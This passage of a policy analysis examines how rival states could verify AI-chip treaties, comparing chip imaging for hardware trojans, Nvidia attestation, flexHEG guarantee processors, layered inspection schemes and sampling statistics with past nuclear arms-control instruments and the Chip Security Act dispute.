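Letting inspectors watch would help, but it is unclear how much a host could let them see. Marleau also asks whether the inspector could provide an object that ought to fail. If it did fail, the inspector would know that the neutron source was on and the detectors were responding. The standard warhead also has to be genuine, a weakness the method shares with templates.

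Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, proposed another comparison of this kind, which uses how particular isotopes respond at particular energies. In computer simulations, it revealed nothing about the warhead's isotopes or geometry and readily detected fakes. These results support the physics of the method but are little evidence of whether a monitor could trust the apparatus in a host's building. This method also required the template to be authenticated beforehand.

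### Comparing fabricated chips with their design files

A monitor that cannot avoid modern chips could try to look inside them. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this in a blind trial on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. Chip designers assemble most logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple operation, and fill the gaps with filler cells that do nothing. Someone at the factory could add a hidden circuit by replacing filler cells with logic cells, or by swapping one logic cell for another.

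The researchers could not modify finished chips, so the red team changed the design files instead, as innovations-report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places, as if the factory had added four logic cells and replaced six others. In total, there were 40 differences among 3.4 million cells.

The blue team did not know where the differences were. It ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope. Software lined the pictures up with the design file and compared each cell with a reference image of its type. The chips below are listed from the oldest manufacturing generation to the newest.

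| Generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. Even on that chip, the software wrongly flagged only about one cell in 4,000, so people could check each flagged cell by eye. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips. At 28 nanometres, a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells, so a clean room and a better microscope would probably help.

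The red team chose its changes at random, so they may have been easier to find than an adversary's would be. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images to see what a more careful adversary could do. They compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, rather than whole pictures. To average out dirt and noise, they built a reference for each type of cell from 50 examples. Their method detected every cell the red team had replaced.

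| Generation | Found by Puschner and colleagues | False alarms | Found by Dorschel and colleagues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The software misclassified bright spots in the 65-nanometre images as vias, which caused the many false alarms. The older method handled those images well, so the team recommends using both methods.

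The team also found that some cells with different functions look the same from the back. The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with identical via patterns, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none, though some of its pairs were nearly identical. An adversary who swapped only cells within such pairs would very probably escape this kind of inspection. The team worked out on paper that a few such swaps could disable a small processor's access controls, but did not manufacture the altered chip.

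Sharper pictures would not fully solve this, because the cells themselves are alike. Designers can avoid the problem if they act early enough. When the team barred the nine cell types in those five pairs from a 28-nanometre design, area, speed and power each worsened by less than 0.05 percent. An adversary could still insert the barred cells, but those cells would no longer resemble anything in the design.

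Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart in newer generations of chips, but they extrapolate from four cell libraries, only one of them at 28 nanometres. The 2026 work used no newer chips than the 2023 trial, and 28 nanometres is several generations behind current AI processors.

Chip size is another obstacle. The images of the 28-nanometre chip covered slightly less than one square millimetre. At the same pace, one microscope would need more than three years to image an 800-square-millimetre processor, about the size of the largest AI chips, and longer for a newer generation with finer detail.

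Imaging also destroys the chip, so the monitor can examine only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining imaging with "cut-and-choose", a form of random selection. If one chip in 100 in a large batch had been altered, destroying 100 randomly chosen chips would have about a 63 percent chance of turning up an altered one. If every chip had been altered, destroying one would be enough. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) considers comprehensive screening infeasible because of the equipment, skilled staff and time each part requires.

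X-rays could in principle image a chip without destroying it. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* reports a scan of a 130-nanometre chip that took just over ten hours and covered a volume equal to a cube about 11 micrometres on each side. Based on the data, two hours might have been enough. The sharpest images are even less practical. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes a resolution of 4 nanometres, but the sample was a piece of a commercial chip less than 5 micrometres across.

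### A changed copy or a flaw in the agreed design

All the chip trials depend on the design file being trustworthy. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude threats from dishonest employees at the design company, compromised design software and malicious design blocks bought from other companies. If any of these had introduced a hidden switch into the design, every chip would match its file and inspection under the microscope would reveal nothing wrong.

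Fuzz testing has the same weakness, because the monitor takes its baseline from a machine it already believes to be clean. Vavrek and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of a program that acts only under certain conditions. The cars' software recognised official tests and reduced emissions during them. An inspector who compared two of these cars of the same model would have found no tampering, because the manufacturer had put the same software in both.

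To find a flaw of this kind, the monitor has to understand the design, not just compare copies of it. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) tested how well software can do this. The researchers automatically planted hidden circuits in industrial-size netlists, with triggers in parts of the circuit that rarely become active, and representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The researchers made the test cases themselves, and a patient human reviewer or another type of tool might have done better. But most public test cases are much smaller, so a detector's success on those is weak evidence that it would work on a large chip.

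The Sandia framework checks the design itself by comparing it with the agreed list of functions, a kind of check that Brotz expects to leave doubt. Joint design, as with the AVNG, gives the monitor a better chance of resolving that doubt. Kütt and Glaser instead chose a processor whose designers had no reason to deceive either side. A monitor that has to accept a vendor's new chip has neither advantage, and a perfect match between the chip and the vendor's file would show only that the factory built what the vendor ordered.

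## Proposals for AI chips that rival states could both trust

Nvidia, the American company whose processors train many of the leading AI models, already sells chips that produce digitally signed reports on their own condition. Companies that rent chips from a cloud provider use these reports to check that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Nvidia designed the feature for commercial use, but most proposals for an AI treaty either build on it or try to replace the parts that a rival state could not trust.

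### How an Nvidia chip attests to its state

Nvidia offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence, which watches over chips in its customers' data centres. Its attestation check has five steps:

1. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on the computers that hold the chips.
2. The agent asks a chip for measurements of its current state, including its firmware.
3. The chip signs the measurements with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia.
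4. The agent sends the signed measurements to an Nvidia service, which compares them with reference values. Nvidia produces these values whenever it builds a new version of the chip's basic firmware.
5. The service answers "pass" or "fail", and the customer sees the result on a dashboard. The check runs daily or on request.

In the IETF's terms, the chip is the attester and Nvidia's service is the verifier. Nvidia also wrote the firmware, issued the certificate and supplied the reference values. A monitor that relied on a "pass" would therefore have to assume all of the following:

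- Nobody has a second copy of the chip's private key. Anyone who had one could make an ordinary computer sign as if it were the chip.
- The chip's first piece of code measures the next layer correctly.
- The firmware that Nvidia approves has no hidden switch.
- The service reports the result it actually finds.
- The American government has not secretly ordered Nvidia to break any of the first four.

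A rival state could drop the fourth assumption by running its own verification service, and rely less on the third by reviewing the firmware's source code. The first two are harder to address because a chip whose key has leaked behaves exactly like one whose key is safe.

Nvidia has published the agent's source code. This helps the data centre's owner, who can see what leaves the building, but a monitor can learn little from it about the code inside the chip.

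A "pass" also covers less than a treaty would need. It shows that the chip's firmware and configuration are approved, but not what the chip is computing, so a chip that passes could still be training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues list verifying the workload, once the system software has been verified, among the unsolved research problems.

The same signing key can help locate a chip. Nvidia's software estimates a chip's position from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes the general method, in which several reference servers around the world each measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return.

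Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets an answer within five milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. The host can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but not nearer. Each side could run its own servers, so neither would have to trust the other's clocks.

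The main security problem with this method is theft of the private key, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with AI risk. A smuggler who extracted the key could leave a small computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Beijing.

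### Who is host and who is monitor

The same Nvidia chip can be the host's equipment or the monitor's, depending on where it is and who is inspecting.

| Chip and location | Monitor | Side that supplied it | What the host fears | What the monitor fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chip in an American data centre | China | Host | Leaks about its AI models | A hidden switch that falsifies the chip's statements |
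| American chip in a Chinese data centre | United States | Monitor | Spying or remote shutdown | Someone opening the chip and extracting its key |
| Chinese chip in a Chinese data centre | United States | Host | Leaks about its AI models | A hidden switch that falsifies the chip's statements |

The first and third cases resemble the Russian-built AVNG. In the American case, the vendor and the data centre's owner are usually different companies. This protects China somewhat against one dishonest AI developer, who would need the vendor's help to rig the chip's firmware, but not against a government that can give orders to both companies.

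China would also have trouble checking the chip. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet side could take apart an American neutron detector. But American export controls forbid the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, so a Chinese monitor could not legally buy samples of the chips whose output it would have to rely on. An agreement would have to exempt samples from these controls.

The second case resembles CargoScan, except that CargoScan was separate from the missile it examined. With an attesting chip, the part that reports to the other side is inside the chip that the Chinese owner bought to do useful work. An owner who stops trusting that part can't remove it and keep the chip.

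### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing trust in a separate part that both sides can examine, rather than in the vendor's chip. The mechanism is called a flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work, which develops an idea of David Dalrymple's.

A flexHEG encloses an AI chip, its memory and a second chip, called the guarantee processor, in a tamper-proof case. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data, sign it and keep records. If sensors detect someone opening the case, a separate mechanism wipes the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. It can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The guarantee processor has no control over this mechanism,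 so nobody can trigger it remotely.

Suppose a state has promised not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It trains one on 1,000 chips, each averaging 10¹⁵ operations a second, for ten days. Each chip's guarantee processor signs a receipt for 8.64 × 10²⁰ operations. The processors then add up the receipts, which total 8.64 × 10²³ operations, and issue a single signed statement that the training took fewer than 10²⁴. The rival state learns nothing else, as with the green light on an information barrier.

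It is harder for the state to show that it trained no larger model, because it has to account for all of its chips' time. If the 1,000 chips ran for 30 days, the state also needs receipts for the other 20 days. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge open problems. For example, a state could do part of the computation elsewhere and bring in the result disguised as training data.

Parties could use flexHEGs only to verify claims, or they could program the guarantee processor to block forbidden work. In the second case, several states would have to sign any change to the rules. The processor might also stop the chip from running unless it received a firmware update about every three months.

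Dalrymple originally wanted chips that enforced agreed rules without reporting to anyone, so no authority would need to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues think this is infeasible for early versions, because it would need nearly flawless hardware and because nobody can see malicious intent in a computation. They expect these versions to need a register of chips and occasional physical inspections.

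They are confident that some version is feasible but think strong physical security and good verification protocols could take several years to develop. They expect early versions to reuse existing parts. A network card could act as the guarantee processor for a whole server, and locks, seals and cameras could replace the tamper-proof case. Governments would later review the vendor's design documents and source code, and take sample chips apart.

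To support their case for international coordination, they quote scientists' joint statement from Beijing in March 2024, which credits Cold War cooperation with helping to avert nuclear war. That cooperation is a precedent for reaching a political agreement, but not for trusting the hardware.

### Who would build the guarantee processor

The supply problem remains with a flexHEG because someone has to design and make the guarantee processor and its case. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers three ways to do this.

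An international body could review an existing design. This is the quickest option, but vendors hurry new chips to market and design them to resist commercial threats rather than hostile states. Using security modules with public designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, would avoid some of these problems, but reviewers could still miss a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two public encryption standards.

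The parties could instead design the components together from the start and justify each choice to one another, much as the two sides did with the AVNG. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be more necessary for the tamper-proof case than for the processor. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a circuit or program meets its specification, but they have no such method for a tamper-proof case.

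If the two sides can't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed, so neither side could falsify a result alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the total cost of the security measures might rise from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's cost.

Simmons's linked authentication channels worked on a similar principle, with each party trusting only the part it had contributed. The double processor has two weaknesses that his signatures did not. First, both sides have to trust the case around whatever compares the two outputs, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting cases from different suppliers. Second, any mismatch locks the device, so a side that could make its own processor fail on command could shut down the other side's chips. If each processor signed with its own key, the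 comparison would not cover the signatures, and the parties would still have to close any subliminal channel in the signature scheme.

Aarne and Petrie also want close oversight of production. Factory machines would make only the approved design unless an international representative unlocked them, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. The testers would also try random inputs and deliberate tampering on about one in 1,000 finished devices, and take detailed images of some of those devices.

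If an attacker put 1,000 rigged devices into production, the sample would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The chance falls to about 10 percent with 100 rigged devices and 0.1 percent with one. Sampling may be enough against a state that wants to train a large model in secret, because it would have to rig many chips. It is much too weak against theft, because stealing a powerful model may take only one compromised device, as Aarne and Petrie note. Testers would also have to recognise the alteration in a sampled device to detect the attack.

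The guarantee processor may be easier to image than the AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the technical volume of the same series, suggests it could be a separate small chip. If a factory made it at 28 nanometres, inspectors could image it with methods researchers have already tried. But the processor has to be fast enough to handle everything going in and out of the AI chip, which may lead its designers to use newer technology that is harder to inspect.

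That volume also suggests an approval process modelled on FIPS 140-3, a standard the American and Canadian governments use to validate security hardware. China would presumably want its own laboratory, or a joint one, to validate the chips.

Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for secret chip factories and data centres, as they have looked for undeclared nuclear sites that the IAEA could follow up on. They cite Operation Outside the Box, Israel's 2007 attack on a suspected Syrian reactor. The case shows how intelligence can find a hidden site, but it is less useful as a precedent for trusting instruments, because neither side had an instrument there whose readings the other needed to trust.

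### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose a six-layer verification scheme for large-scale AI work, meaning thousands of chips running for months. Three layers are technical and three depend on people, so the scheme does not rely on any one device. They intend each layer to be able to verify compliance alone once it is fully developed. The last column of the table gives an example of how another layer could make up for a failure.

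| Layer | What it would observe | How a host might defeat it | What might still catch the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Logs of what the chip has run | A hidden switch from the chip's supplier | Network traffic that does not fit the logs |
| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | A rigged tap | More power use than the declared work needs |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeat runs | Physical signs of computation, and whether declared work gives the same result again | Fake work that consumes power and repeats correctly | An employee who knows the work is fake |
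| Whistleblowers | What staff choose to report | A small, loyal team | Sensors, or foreign intelligence |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff accounts | Staff who lie well | Logs that contradict them |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and secret plans | Good secrecy | A whistleblower, or an inspection of chip factories |

The network taps and sensors are the main monitoring devices outside the chip. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet them, and some versions could work with chips already in use. These features appeal to a monitor that distrusts the chip's vendor. A power meter can be simple enough for both sides to understand, and the monitor can test it with a known load, as INF inspectors tested their scales.

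Interpreting its readings is harder. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that each use one kilowatt at full load, and the host declares work that should occupy 6,000 of them. If the meters show 9 megawatts, then 3 megawatts, enough to run 3,000 chips, is unexplained. The host could say the declared work ran inefficiently. To check this, the monitor would need to know how efficiently the work should have run, which Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem.

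To check declared work, both sides would rerun parts of it on a small group of chips that they guard together. This reduces the number of chips they have to trust from thousands to a few, but those few still come from a vendor, so a hidden switch in all of the vendor's chips would be in them too. Scher and Thiergart call a computing centre that both sides trust "a tall order".

If each of the six layers independently missed half of all violations, together they would miss about 1.6 percent. The layers are not entirely independent, however. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on the same employees, so a state could weaken both by frightening its staff. Network taps and sensors may rely on the same kind of tamper-proof case. If the layers in each of these pairs always failed together, the six would miss about 6 percent of violations, compared with 50 percent for a single layer.

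Baker and colleagues think the human layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect that hosts could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, partly because nobody has built or seriously attacked many of the devices. One task they set is checking whether a scanned chip matches its design file, which Puschner and colleagues did with partial success on older chips.

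These proposals borrow one rule from nuclear non-proliferation. If a state refuses to cooperate with a check, others can presume that it has broken the agreement, even though it may not have. With chips, this rule would work only if the state had no honest reason to refuse, and a state that suspected the monitoring device of spying would have one.

### The institute's catalogue and draft treaty

Scher and Thiergart are more willing to use people in place of hardware, arguing that more physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could locate chips, for example, by visiting data centres, counting them and installing cameras. States could start doing this at once, while reliable location checks built into the chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

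One of their favoured mechanisms limits the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model must keep exchanging large amounts of data, whereas a chip answering users' questions mostly sends out text. A monitor could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but give the group only a slow link to the outside.

Suppose the link carries one megabyte a second. At four bytes per token (a word or piece of a word), the group could send out 100,000 tokens a second using less than half of the link's capacity. Training a 100-billion-parameter model with other groups would require repeatedly exchanging updates of about 200 gigabytes, and each would take more than two days to send. Compressing the updates a thousandfold would cut this to about three minutes, and Scher and Thiergart regard progress in training across many sites as a serious threat to verification.

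They think this approach would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the host's code. Inspectors would have to check the cables and network equipment, which are simpler than the AI chip. The host's secrets would be fairly safe, because the limit works without anyone reading the data.

They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a flexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They wrote that the vast majority of the approaches in their catalogue needed years of research. The shorter estimate seems optimistic if two rival states have to agree on each step, since Luke thought the AVNG project took much too long even with a willing partner.

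The institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, follows the same order. Inspectors would first have continuous physical access to chips, and the parties would later develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside them. Better mechanisms would allow fewer inspections and more permitted uses. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could verify the other independently.

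The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside a monitored facility, nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would reach the lower threshold in about a week and the upper one in about two years.

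Where the parties can't verify how chips are being used, the draft treaty requires the chips to be turned off. This requires the least trust in the vendor, because a monitor can confirm that a chip is off by measuring the current in its power cable, but it is also the most expensive option for an honest host. The INF rules instead put the burden on the monitor, because a Soviet railcar could normally leave without a scan if CargoScan stayed out of order. Under the draft treaty, a monitor that was never satisfied could keep its rival's chips off, so the parties would need a way to settle disputes over whether verification had failed.

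*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites the INF neutron detectors as a precedent because they told missile types apart with little disruption to the bases. The detectors measured neutrons that the missiles unavoidably emitted. The nearest equivalents for a chip are heat and power use, which reveal much less about what the chip is doing.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

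The first public quarrel over these questions began with export controls. In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect advanced chips smuggled to China. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator cited the lawmakers' calls for tracking. It also cited American experts as saying that Nvidia's chips already had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

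Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware. Thubron, in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*, thought this unlikely to convince the Chinese authorities. A state would hear the same denial from a vendor whether or not a back door existed. The regulator asked Nvidia for supporting documents, which would help, but the regulator would need to compare them with the chip.

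By December 2025, Nvidia was privately demonstrating its location software as an optional update. Beijing objected again, although security specialists told TRT World that such checks need not compromise the chip or the customer's data. Both may be right, because even if a location check is harmless by design, China would still have to verify that Nvidia had added nothing else.

The following March, a committee of the House of Representatives approved a version of the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could track chips, though they had never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,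 Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

The committee's text of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic inspections of the buyer's site. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows when an inspection is due can move the evidence beforehand. Rehman adds that nuclear inspectors avoid this with random or short-notice visits.

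Pressure on Nvidia grew in November 2026 over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. American authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China (The Korea Times, *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, which rent out computing on its chips, to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that information from the tool would support American government audits and that it already covered more than 100,000 chips.

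The tool that Nvidia had presented as an aid to its customers thus became a source of evidence for one government. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia had not said when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it covered or what would happen to a company that refused.

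Fleet Intelligence can attest only Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it can't check the H200, which belongs to the older Hopper generation. American chipmakers had received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s, though Nvidia later said it had stopped selling H200s in China. Many of the American chips that China could buy legally therefore couldn't provide the evidence that a treaty based on attestation would need.

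Foster also wants to go beyond tracking. He plans a bill for early 2027 that would let a chip run only with a valid licence, according to the Israeli news site ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. The ynet report cites a study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, which found that timed signals are the cheapest and most effective way to locate chips. But these signals reveal smuggling only after it has happened and can't switch the chip off.

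*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a licence of this kind could work. The chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs it along with the terms of the licence. The chip then checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits, and slows down or stops when the licence expires. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. One published design for the checking circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, roughly nine times as many as the 6502 processor in Kütt and Glaser's detector. The chip holds no secret key for this purpose, so an attacker who opened it could not steal one, but could still try to alter the circuit.

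A circuit that small might be among the easiest parts of the chip for a foreign engineer to check. But checking it would not reassure a Chinese owner, because its declared purpose is to let a foreign authority stop the chip. China could reject a chip with a remote shutdown under the INF rule against devices with functions unconnected to the inspection, even if the United States never used the shutdown.

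This is a problem for the path Petrie and colleagues describe, in which export controls create demand for secure chips and an international agreement later adopts the technology. Companies would gain experience with the hardware and find its faults. But China would first encounter the technology as an American tool for restricting its access to chips, and might not later accept it as neutral.

Baker and colleagues see a possible incentive for China to accept checks on American chips. If the United States could verify how buyers used its chips, it might not need to ban whole countries from buying them. The two sides would still have to agree on who holds the keys.

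In November, the Chinese Foreign Ministry called espionage allegations involving Nvidia unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress continued to move towards mandatory checks. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass.

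## Which nuclear practices carry over to AI chips

Congress may soon require exported American chips to carry a security mechanism, but a rival state would still have to decide whether to trust the mechanism's reports. States have made the same decision about X-ray scanners, neutron counters and plant gauges. The table compares four of those cases with an AI chip.

| Equipment | Supplier | Last side to have it alone | Complexity | Number | What settled doubts |
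|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CargoScan | Monitor | Monitor, before shipment | X-ray source, detector array, computer | One | A visit by experts, and an opened canister in the meantime |
| INF neutron detectors | Monitor | Monitor, before delivery | A neutron counter | At least two in the store | A replacement detector or an opened canister |
| Operator's tank sensors at Rokkasho | Host | Host | Industrial pressure sensors | Sensors on 80 vessels | Readings from other tanks and from the inspectors' own instruments |
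| AVNG | Host, after joint design | Host | Radiation detectors and two computers | One | No treaty used it |
| AI chip in a data centre | Vendor | Vendor or data-centre owner | Billions of transistors | Millions | Nothing agreed |

A side that doubted a reading from CargoScan, the neutron detectors or the tank sensors could turn to another kind of evidence. Inspectors opened a canister, fetched a fresh detector or looked at the next tank. The AVNG did not allow such checks because the object inside was secret, and no treaty ever relied on it. Budgets and politics were much of the reason, so the case proves little by itself, but an AI chip resembles the AVNG more than it resembles the instruments that states did rely on.

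AI chips are also far more numerous than the equipment used in nuclear inspections. Soviet engineers could examine every neutron detector in the store, and Soviet officials could check every crate of CargoScan parts. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre processors in 2023, and its sales have grown rapidly since. Nobody will examine each of those chips, so inspectors will have to check a sample.

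### Taking samples apart

Under the INF rules, the Soviet side picked one of every three American detectors and could cut it up. A Chinese company that owns thousands of American chips could do better by picking samples from its own stock without telling the vendor which ones. If the fear is instead that a host has altered its chips, the monitor would have to pick samples from the host's data centre, preferably when the chips are delivered. Once a chip has been used on a secret AI model, the host may object to its removal, as hosts do with machines that have measured a warhead.

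Suppose someone has altered a share *f* of a large batch and the examiners take *n* chips at random. Each chip is clean with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of picking at least one altered chip is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The table shows the sample size needed for a 95 percent chance and its cost at $30,000 a chip, the price Baker and colleagues use for an Nvidia H100.

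| Share altered | Chips to destroy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1 percent | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | $90 million |
| 0.025 percent | 11,982 | $359 million |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, examiners need to test about 3 ÷ *f* randomly chosen chips, where *f* is the fraction of the batch that is altered. The size of the batch hardly matters if it is large. In a small batch, examiners need fewer chips because each clean one they remove makes the next more likely to be altered. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 are altered, about 260 are enough, compared with the 300 given by the approximation.

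The formula leaves open which share of defective items to look for. According to Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the IAEA starts from the number of defective items a cheat would need to obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, then calculates the chance of finding at least one of them. For chips, the starting point would be the number of altered chips a state would need for forbidden work.

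Suppose a cheat needs 1,000 compromised chips. In a stock of 100,000, that is 1 percent, and a monitor would need to sample about 300 chips. In a stock of four million, it is 0.025 percent, and the monitor would need to sample about 12,000. The sample has to grow with the stock because the cheat needs the same number of compromised chips in either case.

The cost of the chips is manageable, since $359 million is about 0.3 percent of the cost of four million. The main obstacle is the time needed to examine them. At the speed of the 28-nanometre trial, one microscope would need more than three years for a chip of the largest size, so 300 chips would take more than 900 microscope-years. Baker and colleagues suggest grinding several copies of a chip down to different layers and photographing them at the same time, which saves time but requires more chips and microscopes.

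Examiners could also look at only the part of the chip that handles security. If that part covered one square millimetre, an image at the same speed would take about a day and a half, and 300 chips would keep one microscope busy for some 15 months. But the examiners would then have to check that the rest of the chip depends on that part, because it could be a decoy. The IAEA also combines several measurement methods in one plan, which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *IAEA Sampling Plan* covers. Chip examiners could likewise run a quick electrical test on thousands of chips and use the microscope on only a few.

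### A flaw in every chip

The formula assumes that examiners recognise every altered chip they examine. If they recognise one only with probability *q*, the share *f* in the formula becomes *f* × *q*. If *q* is one half, sampling 300 chips from a batch in which 1 percent are altered gives a 78 percent chance of detection instead of 95 percent. If *q* is zero, the chance is zero however many chips they destroy.

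If a vendor puts a backdoor into its design, every chip contains it (*f* = 1), and examining one chip finds it with probability *q*. Examining more chips hardly helps, because the examiners would be applying the same methods to the same circuit, and whatever hid the backdoor in the first chip would hide it in the others.

The examiners would have to understand the design itself, as enthusiasts do with the 6502 processor. Even a chip with one billion transistors would have about 236,000 times as many as the 6502. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026), a survey of the use of language models to find security flaws in chips, warns that flaws introduced before manufacture can remain undetected when a chip is in use. The models can help with tasks such as listing threats and writing tests, but the survey's case study covers only one module of an accelerator whose design Nvidia has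 published, which is far from a complete commercial processor.

Kouzes and Fuller proposed checking software by rebuilding it from its source and comparing the result with the product. This is harder with a chip layout because the design software may produce a different layout on each run. Baker and colleagues also quote a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single modern design, so a small country's inspectors could not easily repeat the work.

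Comparing chips from different vendors is more promising than comparing copies of one vendor's chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that a monitor could run the same computation on devices from several suppliers. If one vendor had hidden a switch that changes results, its chips' results would differ from the others' when the switch acted, unless the vendors had conspired. The examiners would not need to recognise the circuit. But this method finds only backdoors that alter an answer, so it would miss those that leak a key or misreport the firmware.

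A monitor without comparable chips could imitate the vendor's chip in software. One specialist whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would take about 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, so imitating one second of the chip's work would occupy a similar chip for nearly three hours.

### Functions, drawings and updates

The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* includes a test for functions unconnected with the inspection. An AI chip cannot pass this test, because the chip's owner bought it to run any program they choose. The test could apply only to the part of the chip that reports to the monitor.

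Security functions are not separate enough in today's chips. Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's processors have no hardware security module, a region used only for security, and instead use a control processor with broader duties. A later design could include such a module, and negotiators could then list its permitted functions, as the INF negotiators limited a radio to one frequency.

Remote shutdown is the function most likely to break such a rule. Baker and colleagues describe a form of licensing in which a few of the host's own chips would issue the licences that the others need to keep running. The monitor would see which groups of chips requested licences but could not switch them off. The host would still want to keep spare licensing chips somewhere safe, in case someone sabotaged the ones in use.

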